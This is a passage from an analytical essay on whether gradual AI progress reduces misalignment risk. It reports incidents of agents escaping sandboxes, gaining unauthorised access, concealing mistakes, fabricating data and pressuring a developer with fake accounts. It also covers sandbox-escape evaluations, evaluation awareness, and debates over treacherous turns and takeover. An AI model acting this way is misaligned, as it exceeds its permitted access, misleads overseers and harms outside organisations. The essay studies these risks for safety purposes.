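Shah also put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, without extra work by people concerned with the long-term future, at around 90%. He guessed a 70% chance of doom in a discontinuous takeoff, but stressed that he was much less sure of this figure. The two estimates are consistent only if he gave a discontinuous takeoff a probability of at most one in seven. If he had put it at one in ten, discontinuous takeoffs would account for 7 of the 10 percentage points of risk, and the risk in a gradual takeoff would be about 3%. Shah's estimates, like the feedback claim, are therefore about absolute risk. But they compare gradual takeoffs with discontinuous ones, and don't show how much a longer takeoff would help.

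### Failures people saw, and how late

There have been many failures to learn from. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents (AIs that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Six cases that OpenAI published in September came from training or evaluation. They included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

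Other failures affected outsiders. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that this news led the company to review its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These are *warning events*, failures serious enough to learn from but small enough to recover from. If a slow takeoff is now under way, it has produced the warning events that a slow takeoff is supposed to produce.

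But nobody can learn from a failure until somebody notices it, which has often taken months. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the four incidents it published in October "critical", and Forlini writes that it did not discover or disclose them until months later. Late discovery is worse than late disclosure, because a developer that knows about a failure can fix its own models even if nobody else learns of it.

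Outsiders have sometimes found behaviour that the developer had not reported. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to several more websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, which the agents had edited nearly 30 times between May and July. The researchers' data showed that such behaviour was more widespread than people had believed.

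Anthropic's search of its own records illustrates how hard it is to find every incident. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident from January, seven months earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, narrowed these to 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring, but four is a small number to test a search against, and the search could have missed a failure that left no sign of internet access. The review is also a modest example of using existing AI to oversee AI,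 since no team of people could have read nine million transcripts in a few weeks.

Tests before release can miss things too. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise and taken actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). So 9 in 43 is not the rate to expect in ordinary use, but it is still high for a model that had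 been assessed as having a low level of misaligned behaviour.

The record mostly supports the feedback claim on visibility, because people noticed these failures in systems that were not capable of taking control of anything. But they often noticed late, and a seven-month delay matters more when models improve faster.

### What a failure teaches

Learning from a failure requires knowing what caused it. In August 2025, before most of these cases, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* listed what investigators would need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. It recommended that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

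Published reports of AI incidents often contain little detail. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 catalogue, an AI agent searched public documents for incidents described in enough detail to include and found 24. Anthropic's system cards (the long documents that accompany its models) supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. Companies anonymously shared two more. Anthropic's count is higher because it had published more, so these figures don't show how often each company's models misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that limited information often made even the included cases harder to grade and interpret.

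The cause of a failure also determines which risk it is evidence about. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the open internet. An AI with exactly the aims its developers intended might have done much the same if it believed what it had been told, so under the counting rule used here, such a failure is at least partly an accident. Better test environments would help, but they might lower the risk from other sources more than misalignment risk.

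The AISI case is closer to what people worry about, since Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Yet this too happened during a task that somebody had set. Anthropic's documentation for the next model, Mythos 5.1, similarly describes misbehaviour that served the user's task rather than any independent goal. This misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

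That is good news about Mythos 5.1, but it is less clearly good for the relevance link. Developers are learning a lot about agents that go too far to finish a job, which could well be how a future catastrophe starts. They have learned much less about an AI that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Christiano said in his interview that seeing an AI attempt such a *treacherous turn*, without catastrophic results, was the kind of evidence that might change his mind about the risk. Researchers would then have an example to study, but also reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

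Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, partly because of experience with earlier models. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. Smooth progress makes it safer to infer from weaker systems to stronger ones, though some researchers deny that this inference can ever be valid for the first system able to take control.

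### Remedies for known faults

The best-measured correction so far concerns *sandboxes*, isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, Anthropic's evaluation of whether its models respect these limits. The testers give a model a routine task inside a deliberately weakened sandbox and leave something outside that would help the model finish. A news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds further details. Siren has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may mention urgency or ask the model to search for what it needs, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first to protect real systems. The models run without the safeguards Anthropic builds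 into its products.

In tests of this design, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, did so in 3.1%, a nearly 13-fold drop in about five months. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports all three figures.

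How large the improvement looks depends on which behavior is counted. Anthropic separates reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable grounds for thinking this is allowed. On the last and most serious measure, 杨 gives 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But these newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

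Some remedies work without retraining the model. Anthropic added a passage to the instructions that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked the access it needed. This cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on each command before it ran, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5, which had behaved worst. Anthropic warns that the test rates aren't probabilities of harm in real use, and that these measures don't replace building the sandbox properly.

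AISI had to correct a fault of its own after its August incident. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it had made these changes and was able to resume most of the work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). With OpenAI's two-week training pause in July, this makes several cases in which an organisation noticed a failure, paused the work and changed something within weeks or months.

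### Adoption by other developers

A remedy adopted by one company doesn't protect anyone from another company's AI. If five developers matter and each independently has a 90% chance of adopting a remedy, the chance that all five adopt it is 59%, close to the 60% in the opening example. With ten developers, the chance is 35%. Slow takeoffs tend to have more developers near the front, so the extra time that helps people find a remedy may also increase the number of developers who have to adopt it.

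In practice the odds are better than this, because developers copy one another. Anthropic published the results of its first review nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and encouraged other laboratories to conduct their own reviews. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for publicly reporting unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The six cases from that month were the first reports under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

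But these examples come from two American companies and one British institute that are all unusually willing to discuss such incidents, so they provide little evidence about developers that publish none. Britain has also had time to regulate but has produced little regulation of this kind. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) states that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most advanced systems. AISI aims to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements.

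Cost probably matters a great deal as well. Any company can add a paragraph of instructions to its agents at almost no expense, and Anthropic has published evidence that this works. Slowing down would cost more. When OpenAI released its September cases, it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If that is right, slowing down may be the most important remedy, but it may also be the one a developer is least able to adopt alone.

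### Whether fixes carry over to stronger systems

All of this is evidence that developers fix faults they know about. For the feedback claim to hold, what they learn from fixing weaker systems must also make much stronger ones safe, including in situations nobody has tested.

A good test would apply a remedy developed on a weaker model, unchanged, to a considerably stronger one and look for failures that nobody had trained against. The fall from 39% to 3.1% doesn't come from such a test, because Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2 after it knew about the problem and may in effect have fixed the new model separately. Anthropic's researchers think that examples in the training data and reinforcement learning that taught models to respect boundaries may both have contributed to the fall, but that other causes remain unidentified. That uncertainty makes it hard to predict whether the fix will work next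 time.

Mythos 5.2 provides some evidence on the other side. It is stronger than earlier models, but at least over this step, greater ability did not bring the old behaviour back. In a test that asked models to rediscover 1,829 known security flaws, it found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An engineer at Mozilla told Anthropic that it had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1 in scans of the Firefox browser. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes gains in coding, reasoning and vision.

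The added instructions come even closer to a proper test, because Anthropic tried the same kind of remedy on models of different strength. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate of reaching outside fell from 21–32% to about 2% or less. This reduction of at least 90% was near the top of the range for all the models, so the remedy did not weaken as the models improved. But it relies on the model being inclined to follow instructions, and a seriously misaligned AI might not be.

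The steps between these models are also fairly small. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) describes each new model as moderately more capable than the last. He tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains "low". On biological threats, though, he expects some future model to be a step change, and he isn't convinced the company's methods would catch it in advance. Alignment tests that compare each model with the one before could also miss a step change.

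Fixing one fault doesn't stop another from getting worse. The rate of misaligned use in the sandbox tests halved between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic also found a problem that the sandbox figures didn't show. Under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

The hardest problem for the feedback claim is that a model may behave better in tests because it recognises them. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. Better training should improve behaviour in ordinary use too, but if the cause was awareness, the models may have improved little outside the tests.

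Anthropic has measured how common evaluation awareness is. Its investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit and judged that, in 43% of transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on the model's behaviour.

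For test awareness alone to explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise the test in about 92% of scenarios. This assumes that it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and exactly like Mythos 5 whenever it does not. The 92% is far above the 43% found in a different set of tests, so at face value some of the improvement is probably real, but awareness could be higher or lower in the sandbox. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such awareness generally makes good behaviour in tests weaker feedback about behaviour in use.

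In 2019, Shah thought that he and more pessimistic researchers probably disagreed mainly over whether the field would solve the problems it saw or apply a "bandaid fix that doesn't scale". One reader of the Alignment Newsletter took the pessimistic side, arguing that machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something appears to work. Events in 2026 give Shah's view some support. Developers did respond to the warnings, and the newest models misuse outside resources far less, even without special instructions. But nobody yet knows whether those models have learned to respect limits in general or only the kinds of limits Anthropic trained and tested them on.

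Shah contrasted his fellow optimists with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long known for its pessimism about alignment. According to Shah, most machine-learning researchers expect to try things until something works, while MIRI expects trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work. Such a solution would pass every test on weaker systems but fail the first time researchers used it on a system strong enough to take control.

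## Whether gradual progress gives more than one attempt

MIRI is pessimistic about trial and error even if takeoff is slow. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue that people get one real attempt at aligning an AI able to take over the world. If that is right, a slow takeoff gives people more practice but no second attempt. The main dispute is over how much that practice helps.

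### The argument from the critical try

The *critical try* is the first time anyone runs an AI that could take control irreversibly. The argument about it has five steps:

1. People will eventually build an AI that is able to take control of the world and keep it.
2. Every AI before that one was unable to, or it would itself have been the first.
3. Whatever people have learned by then, they learned from AIs that had no real chance of taking over.
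4. If the first AI with a real chance is misaligned, it takes over, and nobody can go back and fix the mistake.
5. The real test of alignment therefore comes once, however many weaker systems came before it and however slowly they arrived.

Nothing in the list refers to speed. By definition, all earlier systems lacked the ability, whether the takeoff lasts a week or forty years. The step from misalignment to takeover needs more support, so the book argues that nearly any aim gives an AI a reason to gain power and to remove people who might switch it off.

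The list shows that there is one test, but not that people will fail it. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's far stronger thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. To support this, Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers train AIs without understanding how they work inside, and that this training produces strange aims nobody chose. One reviewer, Peter Wildeford, compared the resulting task to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency on the first try.

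### Collier's objection and the rebuttal

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2025) objected that people will have more than one shot if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thought the claim of a single shot assumed, without saying so, that today's AIs are too unlike a future superintelligence for us to learn anything from studying them. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier wrote that it has spent plenty of time there.

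In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, denied that the argument needs this premise. He imagined an asteroid heading for Earth, detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers know about spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt, because a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. He said MIRI considers present alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. He agreed that a long period with weaker AIs would be useful and that their failures would probably teach people something. But those would be failures at related and probably easier goals. If a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, people still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

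Harms is right that there is only one shot, but his analogy leaves open how likely it is to hit, and practice can change that a great deal. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and altered its orbit around a larger one. That test improved the odds of stopping a dangerous asteroid detected late, even though there would still be only one chance to do it.

In her reply to Harms, Clara Collier conceded that she had overstated the book's position by tying it to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but she still thought the book's case required some radical discontinuity. She also argued that "Taking over the world is a two-place function", meaning that whether an AI can do it depends on the world as well as on the AI. A plan that relies on engineered biology, for instance, might fail because data is lacking or because it needs months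 of laboratory experiments, however clever the planner. She expected a very wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't take over alone, and what happens in that range depends on how people respond, both on their own and working with AI.

Stronger defences can delay the critical try. Suppose that on the earlier capability scale, with human level at 100, an AI would need 150 to take over the world as it is now. Better computer security, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and a large workforce of trustworthy AI guards might raise the requirement to 170. If AI gains ten points a year, the critical try would then come two years later, giving researchers two more years of experience. If the defences kept raising the requirement by ten points every year, the critical try would never come.

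That last possibility is the best hope in Collier's reply, and it resembles what the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan proposed in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). He thought a society that meets weak models first can build up an "immune system" whose defences strengthen as the models do. Cotra, his partner in the conversation, replied that he was assuming the balance between attack and defence would be favourable. Misalignment adds a further problem, because the best guards would themselves be AIs. The book describes a world with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for a day when changing sides would succeed, and guards like that would make success harder only until they joined in.

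The ability to take over also comes in degrees. An AI might have a 1% chance of succeeding, its successor 5%, and a much later model 95%. If a misaligned AI tries to take over when its chance is 5%, people survive 19 times out of 20 and get a very clear warning. If it waits until its chance is 95%, they get no such warning beforehand. Continuous progress therefore gives people something like a second attempt if misaligned AIs are impatient. They might be, since a model that expects its developer to replace it within months may never get a better chance, but it would be rash to count on that.

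### One attempt, with practice

Three years before the book came out, Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, that Yudkowsky often blurred two claims. Christiano accepted the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it.

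Suppose an unpractised attempt to align a takeover-capable AI would have a 50% chance of success. If we could survive failures and make three independent attempts, all three would fail 12.5% of the time. If practice raised the chance of success to 90%, a single attempt would fail 10% of the time. Good practice can therefore reduce the risk more than two extra attempts would, so we can't infer much about the risk from the number of attempts alone.

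Christiano thought researchers had a lot to practise on. They can study toy models of alignment failure and work towards standards they can't yet meet for understanding the inside of a network. He also disputed Yudkowsky's picture of a drastic leap from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually grows. He thought people could even study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its programmers, though that failure sounds the hardest to rehearse.

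Christiano was much less optimistic that anyone would use the practice. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but developers will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. They won't have to solve it to keep going, and they won't be able to tell clearly which of their experiments resemble the dangerous case. Christiano concluded that the critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. He also expected it to take years, possibly only months, to go from AI having a large impact to the world being unrecognisably transformed, which leaves institutions little time to improve.

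### Each generation aligning the next

The philosopher William MacAskill relied on Christiano's distinction in his review of the book, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length. ("FOOM" is a nickname for an intelligence explosion.) He complained that the book skips what he considers the crucial period between current models and strong superintelligence. In that period, people could use vast amounts of AI labour for alignment work, and they would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. As in Hadshar and Dalton's example, each generation of AI would help align the next, starting with one slightly below human level.

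The critical try still comes at the step that first produces an AI able to take over. But the people facing it have help from earlier AIs, and the new system is only a little stronger than ones they have already dealt with.

Splitting a takeoff into smaller steps lowers the total risk only if the danger of each step shrinks faster than its size, because there are more steps. Suppose a takeoff has ten steps, each with a 2% chance of leaving a fault in the new system that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Suppose instead that it has twenty steps half the size. If halving a step also halves the chance of a hidden fault, to 1%, the total is still about 18%. If it cuts the chance to a quarter, 0.5%, the total falls to about 10%. MacAskill's argument gives some reason to expect the danger to shrink faster than the step, since an overseer nearly as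 capable as the new system should miss less. But if an early helper is subtly misaligned, it may pass its fault on to every later model, and then the steps aren't independent.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepted that slower progress would help, but only in the way that having ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold. He thought alignment research was at the stage of interesting philosophical ideas, far from the technical insight that would make success within the decade highly likely. He also agreed that alignment needn't be perfect, but thought a superintelligence would have to meet a much higher standard than behaving well enough to keep customers.

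The alchemists illustrate a field with no workable theory, but they are a weaker argument about alignment, because no chemical method could transmute lead, whereas people disagree about whether current methods can align a stronger AI. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill*, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all present work would be insufficient, including work done with the help of nearly human-level AI and in time gained through control measures or deals with misaligned AIs. He suggested 1–40% as an example of a "high, but not extremely high" risk of AI takeover, and has elsewhere put his own estimate at 1–10%. He also expects progress to speed up, and his best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates.

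### "Progress will jump" and "gradualism wouldn't help"

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling misaligned AI, argued with Yudkowsky about a story in which a city raises a dragon that will eventually be able to burn it down. Yudkowsky maintained that the city has the same problem whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* records Shlegeris's complaint that the people he was arguing with kept switching between "X is true" and "Even if AI capabilities increased gradually, X would be true". He had been trying to discuss only the gradual case.

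His review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), applies the same distinction to the book. Shlegeris was sympathetic to the premise that building superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. The conclusion that everyone will die also requires either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's or that the differences won't matter. By then, researchers may have had pretty powerful AI for years and have much more experience of AIs taking unintended actions with bad consequences. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares relied on the claim that the differences won't matter and gave almost no argument for it.

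The two additions affect the feedback claim differently. If progress is going to jump, slowing AI down in a way that smooths out the jumps could still save people, but only if gradual progress would help. Someone can reasonably hold both that progress will jump and that gradual progress wouldn't help much, as Bensinger does when he argues that progress probably won't stay slow and steady and that slowness would help only modestly anyway. But evidence for the first view doesn't support the second, so each needs its own argument.

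The book's main story is about Sable, a fictional AI that finds a way past the methods meant to restrain it when its developer leaves it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Harms pointed out that the book deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until people have lost control, so that the case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Collier still saw a discontinuity, because Sable's new way of thinking breaks the oversight overnight. A commenter replied that the book describes AI models having similar thoughts as early as 2024, and that large training runs often combine several technical advances. Even if the commenter is right about how training works, a story in which oversight collapses overnight is poor evidence about a takeoff in which oversight would weaken over three years.

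### A fault that appears early

The disagreement is easier to judge for a specific fault, such as an AI learning to get around restrictions that keep it from finishing a task. Weak systems already do this, as in the sandbox tests of 2026, and people can survive these failures and study them. A stronger AI might do the same with far more at stake.

Gradual progress clearly helps here, since researchers can try a remedy on one model and see whether it lasts on the next. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI has some such fault, and that a faulty AI would reveal it in 1% of tests. It would get through 300 tests without revealing anything about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. After 300 clean tests, the chance that the AI is faulty has dropped from 20% to

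(0.2 × 0.049) / (0.2 × 0.049 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%.

The calculation assumes that nobody has trained the visible signs away. If developers reward an AI for clean tests, the fault may start to show in one test in 10,000 instead of one in 100, and 300 clean results are then almost no evidence that the fault is absent. Commenters under Clara Collier's reply quoted a mild example from the book. In 2022 companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and two years later users found that asking for forbidden material in Portuguese still helped them get around the training. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that training often suppresses the expression of a skill without removing the skill. But people did find the gap, in a system that couldn't harm them much, and gradual progress is supposed to provide that kind of discovery. Collier added that supervision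 has also worked in plenty of cases.

People can also see an early fault and carry on. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, after seals in a booster rocket got too cold. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, and NASA kept flying. A commenter under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* used the disaster to show that safety can fail all at once, but this fault had first appeared in a milder form.

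### A fault that appears only when takeover is possible

An AI might follow human instructions for as long as disobedience could not succeed, then take over as soon as it could. In Harms's account, an AI that can't take over may never think about doing so, because such thoughts don't help it achieve any of its goals. The first really dangerous AI might then also be the first to put serious effort into scheming. Harms considered this hard to judge, and said that his argument that there is only one attempt doesn't depend on it.

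Ordinary tests cannot detect a fault that shows only when an AI believes it could take over. An AI with this fault passes them all, just as an aligned one does, so a 20% estimate that the AI has the fault should stay at 20% after 300 clean results, or after 300,000. Gradual progress adds more tests of the same kind. Researchers could try to fake an opportunity for takeover, but this works only if the AI believes the opportunity is real, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

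In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shlegeris treated the likelihood of such a fault as a question about two thresholds, the capability at which AIs begin to plot against people and the capability at which they could win. If plotting begins well before AIs could win, researchers can catch weak plotters and test remedies on them. If it begins well after, people can get help from AIs that are far more capable than they are and aren't plotting. People get neither advantage only when the thresholds nearly coincide. On the capability scale used above, suppose takeover becomes possible at 150 and plotting is equally likely to begin anywhere between 100 and 200. The chance that it begins within five points of 150 is then only 10%.

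That figure assumes the two thresholds are independent, but the fault Harms describes arises when they aren't. If an AI starts to plot *because* it could now win, the thresholds coincide however wide the range is. Some dependence seems likely, since an AI that can see a takeover would work can also take that into account. Complete dependence is harder to believe, because it requires that no weaker model ever misjudges its chances and tries too soon, or reveals what it would do when it has a partial or local opportunity to escape control. People often overestimate their chances, and AI models so far have shown little restraint.

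The length of the takeoff also matters. If plotting begins 20 points before takeover becomes possible, researchers have two years to work on it at ten points of progress a year, but 60 days at one point every three days.

Even when researchers can't detect misalignment from an AI's behaviour, gradual progress may help indirectly. They would have more time to develop ways of reading an AI's aims from its inner workings. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about this field. Earlier AIs might contribute to the research, provided they aren't misaligned in the same way, and better defences could delay the point at which AI is able to take over. These benefits are more speculative than those of testing a remedy and seeing whether it works.

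### How much gradualism lowers the risk

Suppose misalignment risk would be 20% if nobody corrected anything. Part of that comes from faults that appear early and the rest from faults that appear only when takeover is possible. If correction works on a fraction c of the early faults and on none of the late ones,

M = early × (1 − c) + late.

| Where the 20% comes from | M if 30% of early faults are corrected | M if 80% are corrected |
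|---|---|---|
| 18 points early, 2 late | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| 10 points early, 10 late | 17% | 12% |
| 2 points early, 18 late | 19.4% | 18.4% |

Gradualism lowers the absolute risk a lot only if most of the danger comes from faults that appear early and people correct most of those faults in ways that still work at the critical try. Any other large reduction would require dealing with the late faults. If better inspection or trustworthy AI helpers removed half of them, the 12% in the middle row would fall to 7%.

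The reduction is small if either condition fails. Even excellent correction achieves little if nearly all the danger comes late. Early warnings also do little good if developers treat only the visible signs or carry on as NASA did. The reduction is zero if every dangerous fault is triggered by the ability to take over, inspection and AI helpers are no use against such faults, and defences don't postpone the critical try. It is also zero if people correct none of the faults they see, which is roughly an extreme version of Christiano's worry about institutions.

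In the 2025 exchange, MIRI and its critics agreed on the weakest form of the feedback claim, that gradual progress lowers misalignment risk by some amount. Harms thought lessons from weaker systems would help, and Bensinger thought extra years would help a little. They disagree about the amount, and having only one critical try doesn't settle it. The book's view that gradualism would leave the risk close to certainty requires showing either that nearly all the danger appears too late to study or that people will fail to fix most of what they see. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against the first, since weak models have already broken rules to reach a goal. Whether they are evidence against the second depends on whether the fixes also work on much stronger models.

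## When a longer takeoff leaves misalignment risk unchanged or raises it

A longer takeoff helps people correct misaligned AI only if that work continues at the same pace while AI progress slows. If both slow down together, the extra time doesn't help. And if new dangers keep appearing each year regardless of how fast AI progresses, a longer takeoff can be worse than a short one.

### How fast faults appear and how fast people fix them

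A toy model shows when extra time helps. Capability rises at *g* steps a year, and each step adds *a* new faults. People and their AI tools fix each fault at a rate of *r* + *kg* a year, so a rate of 2 means that a fault lasts six months on average. The *r* part runs at a human pace, as when a committee reviews an incident or a parliament passes a law. The *kg* part scales with AI progress, as when developers train known faults out of each new model. The stock of faults settles where fixes match arrivals:

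faults = ag / (r + kg).

With *a* = 10, the three versions below differ only in who or what sets the pace of repair.

| Steps of progress a year | Both kinds of repair (r = 1, k = 1) | Repair tied to AI progress (r = 0, k = 1) | Repair at a human pace (r = 1, k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |

Extra calendar time reduces the number of faults only through *r*. When all repair depends on AI progress, a takeoff sixteen times slower leaves the same number of faults, because repairs are also sixteen times slower.

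This is a problem for the most ambitious version of the feedback claim, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. If most of the repair comes from having a better model to do it, then most of it belongs in *k* and would arrive just as reliably in a fast takeoff. But AI auditors don't stop working when capability stops rising. A thousand copies of today's best model could look for faults for years, and that labour belongs in *r* even though no person does it. So a slow takeoff helps if the auditors keep working until the next model arrives, unless safety improves only with a better model.

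Faults can also arrive with the calendar. Users find new uses for a system, attackers probe it, and the world drifts away from the conditions in which developers tested it. If *b* faults a year arrive this way, the stock becomes

faults = (ag + b) / (r + kg).

With *b* = 2 and repair tied entirely to AI progress, slowing down raises the stock from 10.5 at four steps a year to 12 at one step and 18 at a quarter of a step. In general, a slower takeoff lowers the stock only when *ar* is larger than *bk*. With *a* = 10 and both repair rates at 1, slowing down raises the stock only if more than ten calendar-driven faults arise each year.

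### EleutherAI's model of oversight

In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a far more detailed model of the same contest, mostly the work of David Johnston. It divides the AI labour that goes into building the next AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct future systems. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee and tends to pass this trait on to them. Each pool's size is its share of tasks, so one AI system can contribute to both.

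The model starts with 5% of AI labour uncooperative. Three processes then change that share:

- **Error.** About 6% of the effort that goes into reproducing cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative AI instead.
- **Detection.** Monitoring initially covers about half of the misbehaviour. Uncooperative AI works on evading it, and automation creates new places for faults to hide even when no AI is trying to hide them.
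- **Repair.** Developers fix the faults they have documented, with a half-life of about four months. At the start, they have fixed roughly 28% of all misbehaviour.

With these central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as the threshold of high risk. It rises slowly, passing 10% roughly 1.4 years after AI labour has matched human labour and taking more than five years from that point to pass 20%. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain parameters at random, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below the threshold. Halving the error rate, tripling the monitoring, or making repairs about six times as fast would each keep the central case below 10%. Faster repair alone can't push the share much below 8%, however, because problems have to be found before they can be fixed.

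One unit of time in this model passes whenever AI labour grows by a fixed proportion, whether that takes a month or a decade. The rates of production, detection and repair are all defined per unit of this time, so takeoff speed cancels out of the equations. EleutherAI describes the dynamics as "indifferent to takeoff speed" because a faster takeoff follows the same path in less calendar time. The model corresponds to the toy model with *r* = 0.

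Changing only the initial uncooperative share, or how often human developers make errors, doesn't change the long-run result, because AI labour eventually far exceeds human labour. On these assumptions, years of cautious work before AI takes over the research would have no lasting effect unless they also changed the later rates of error, detection or repair.

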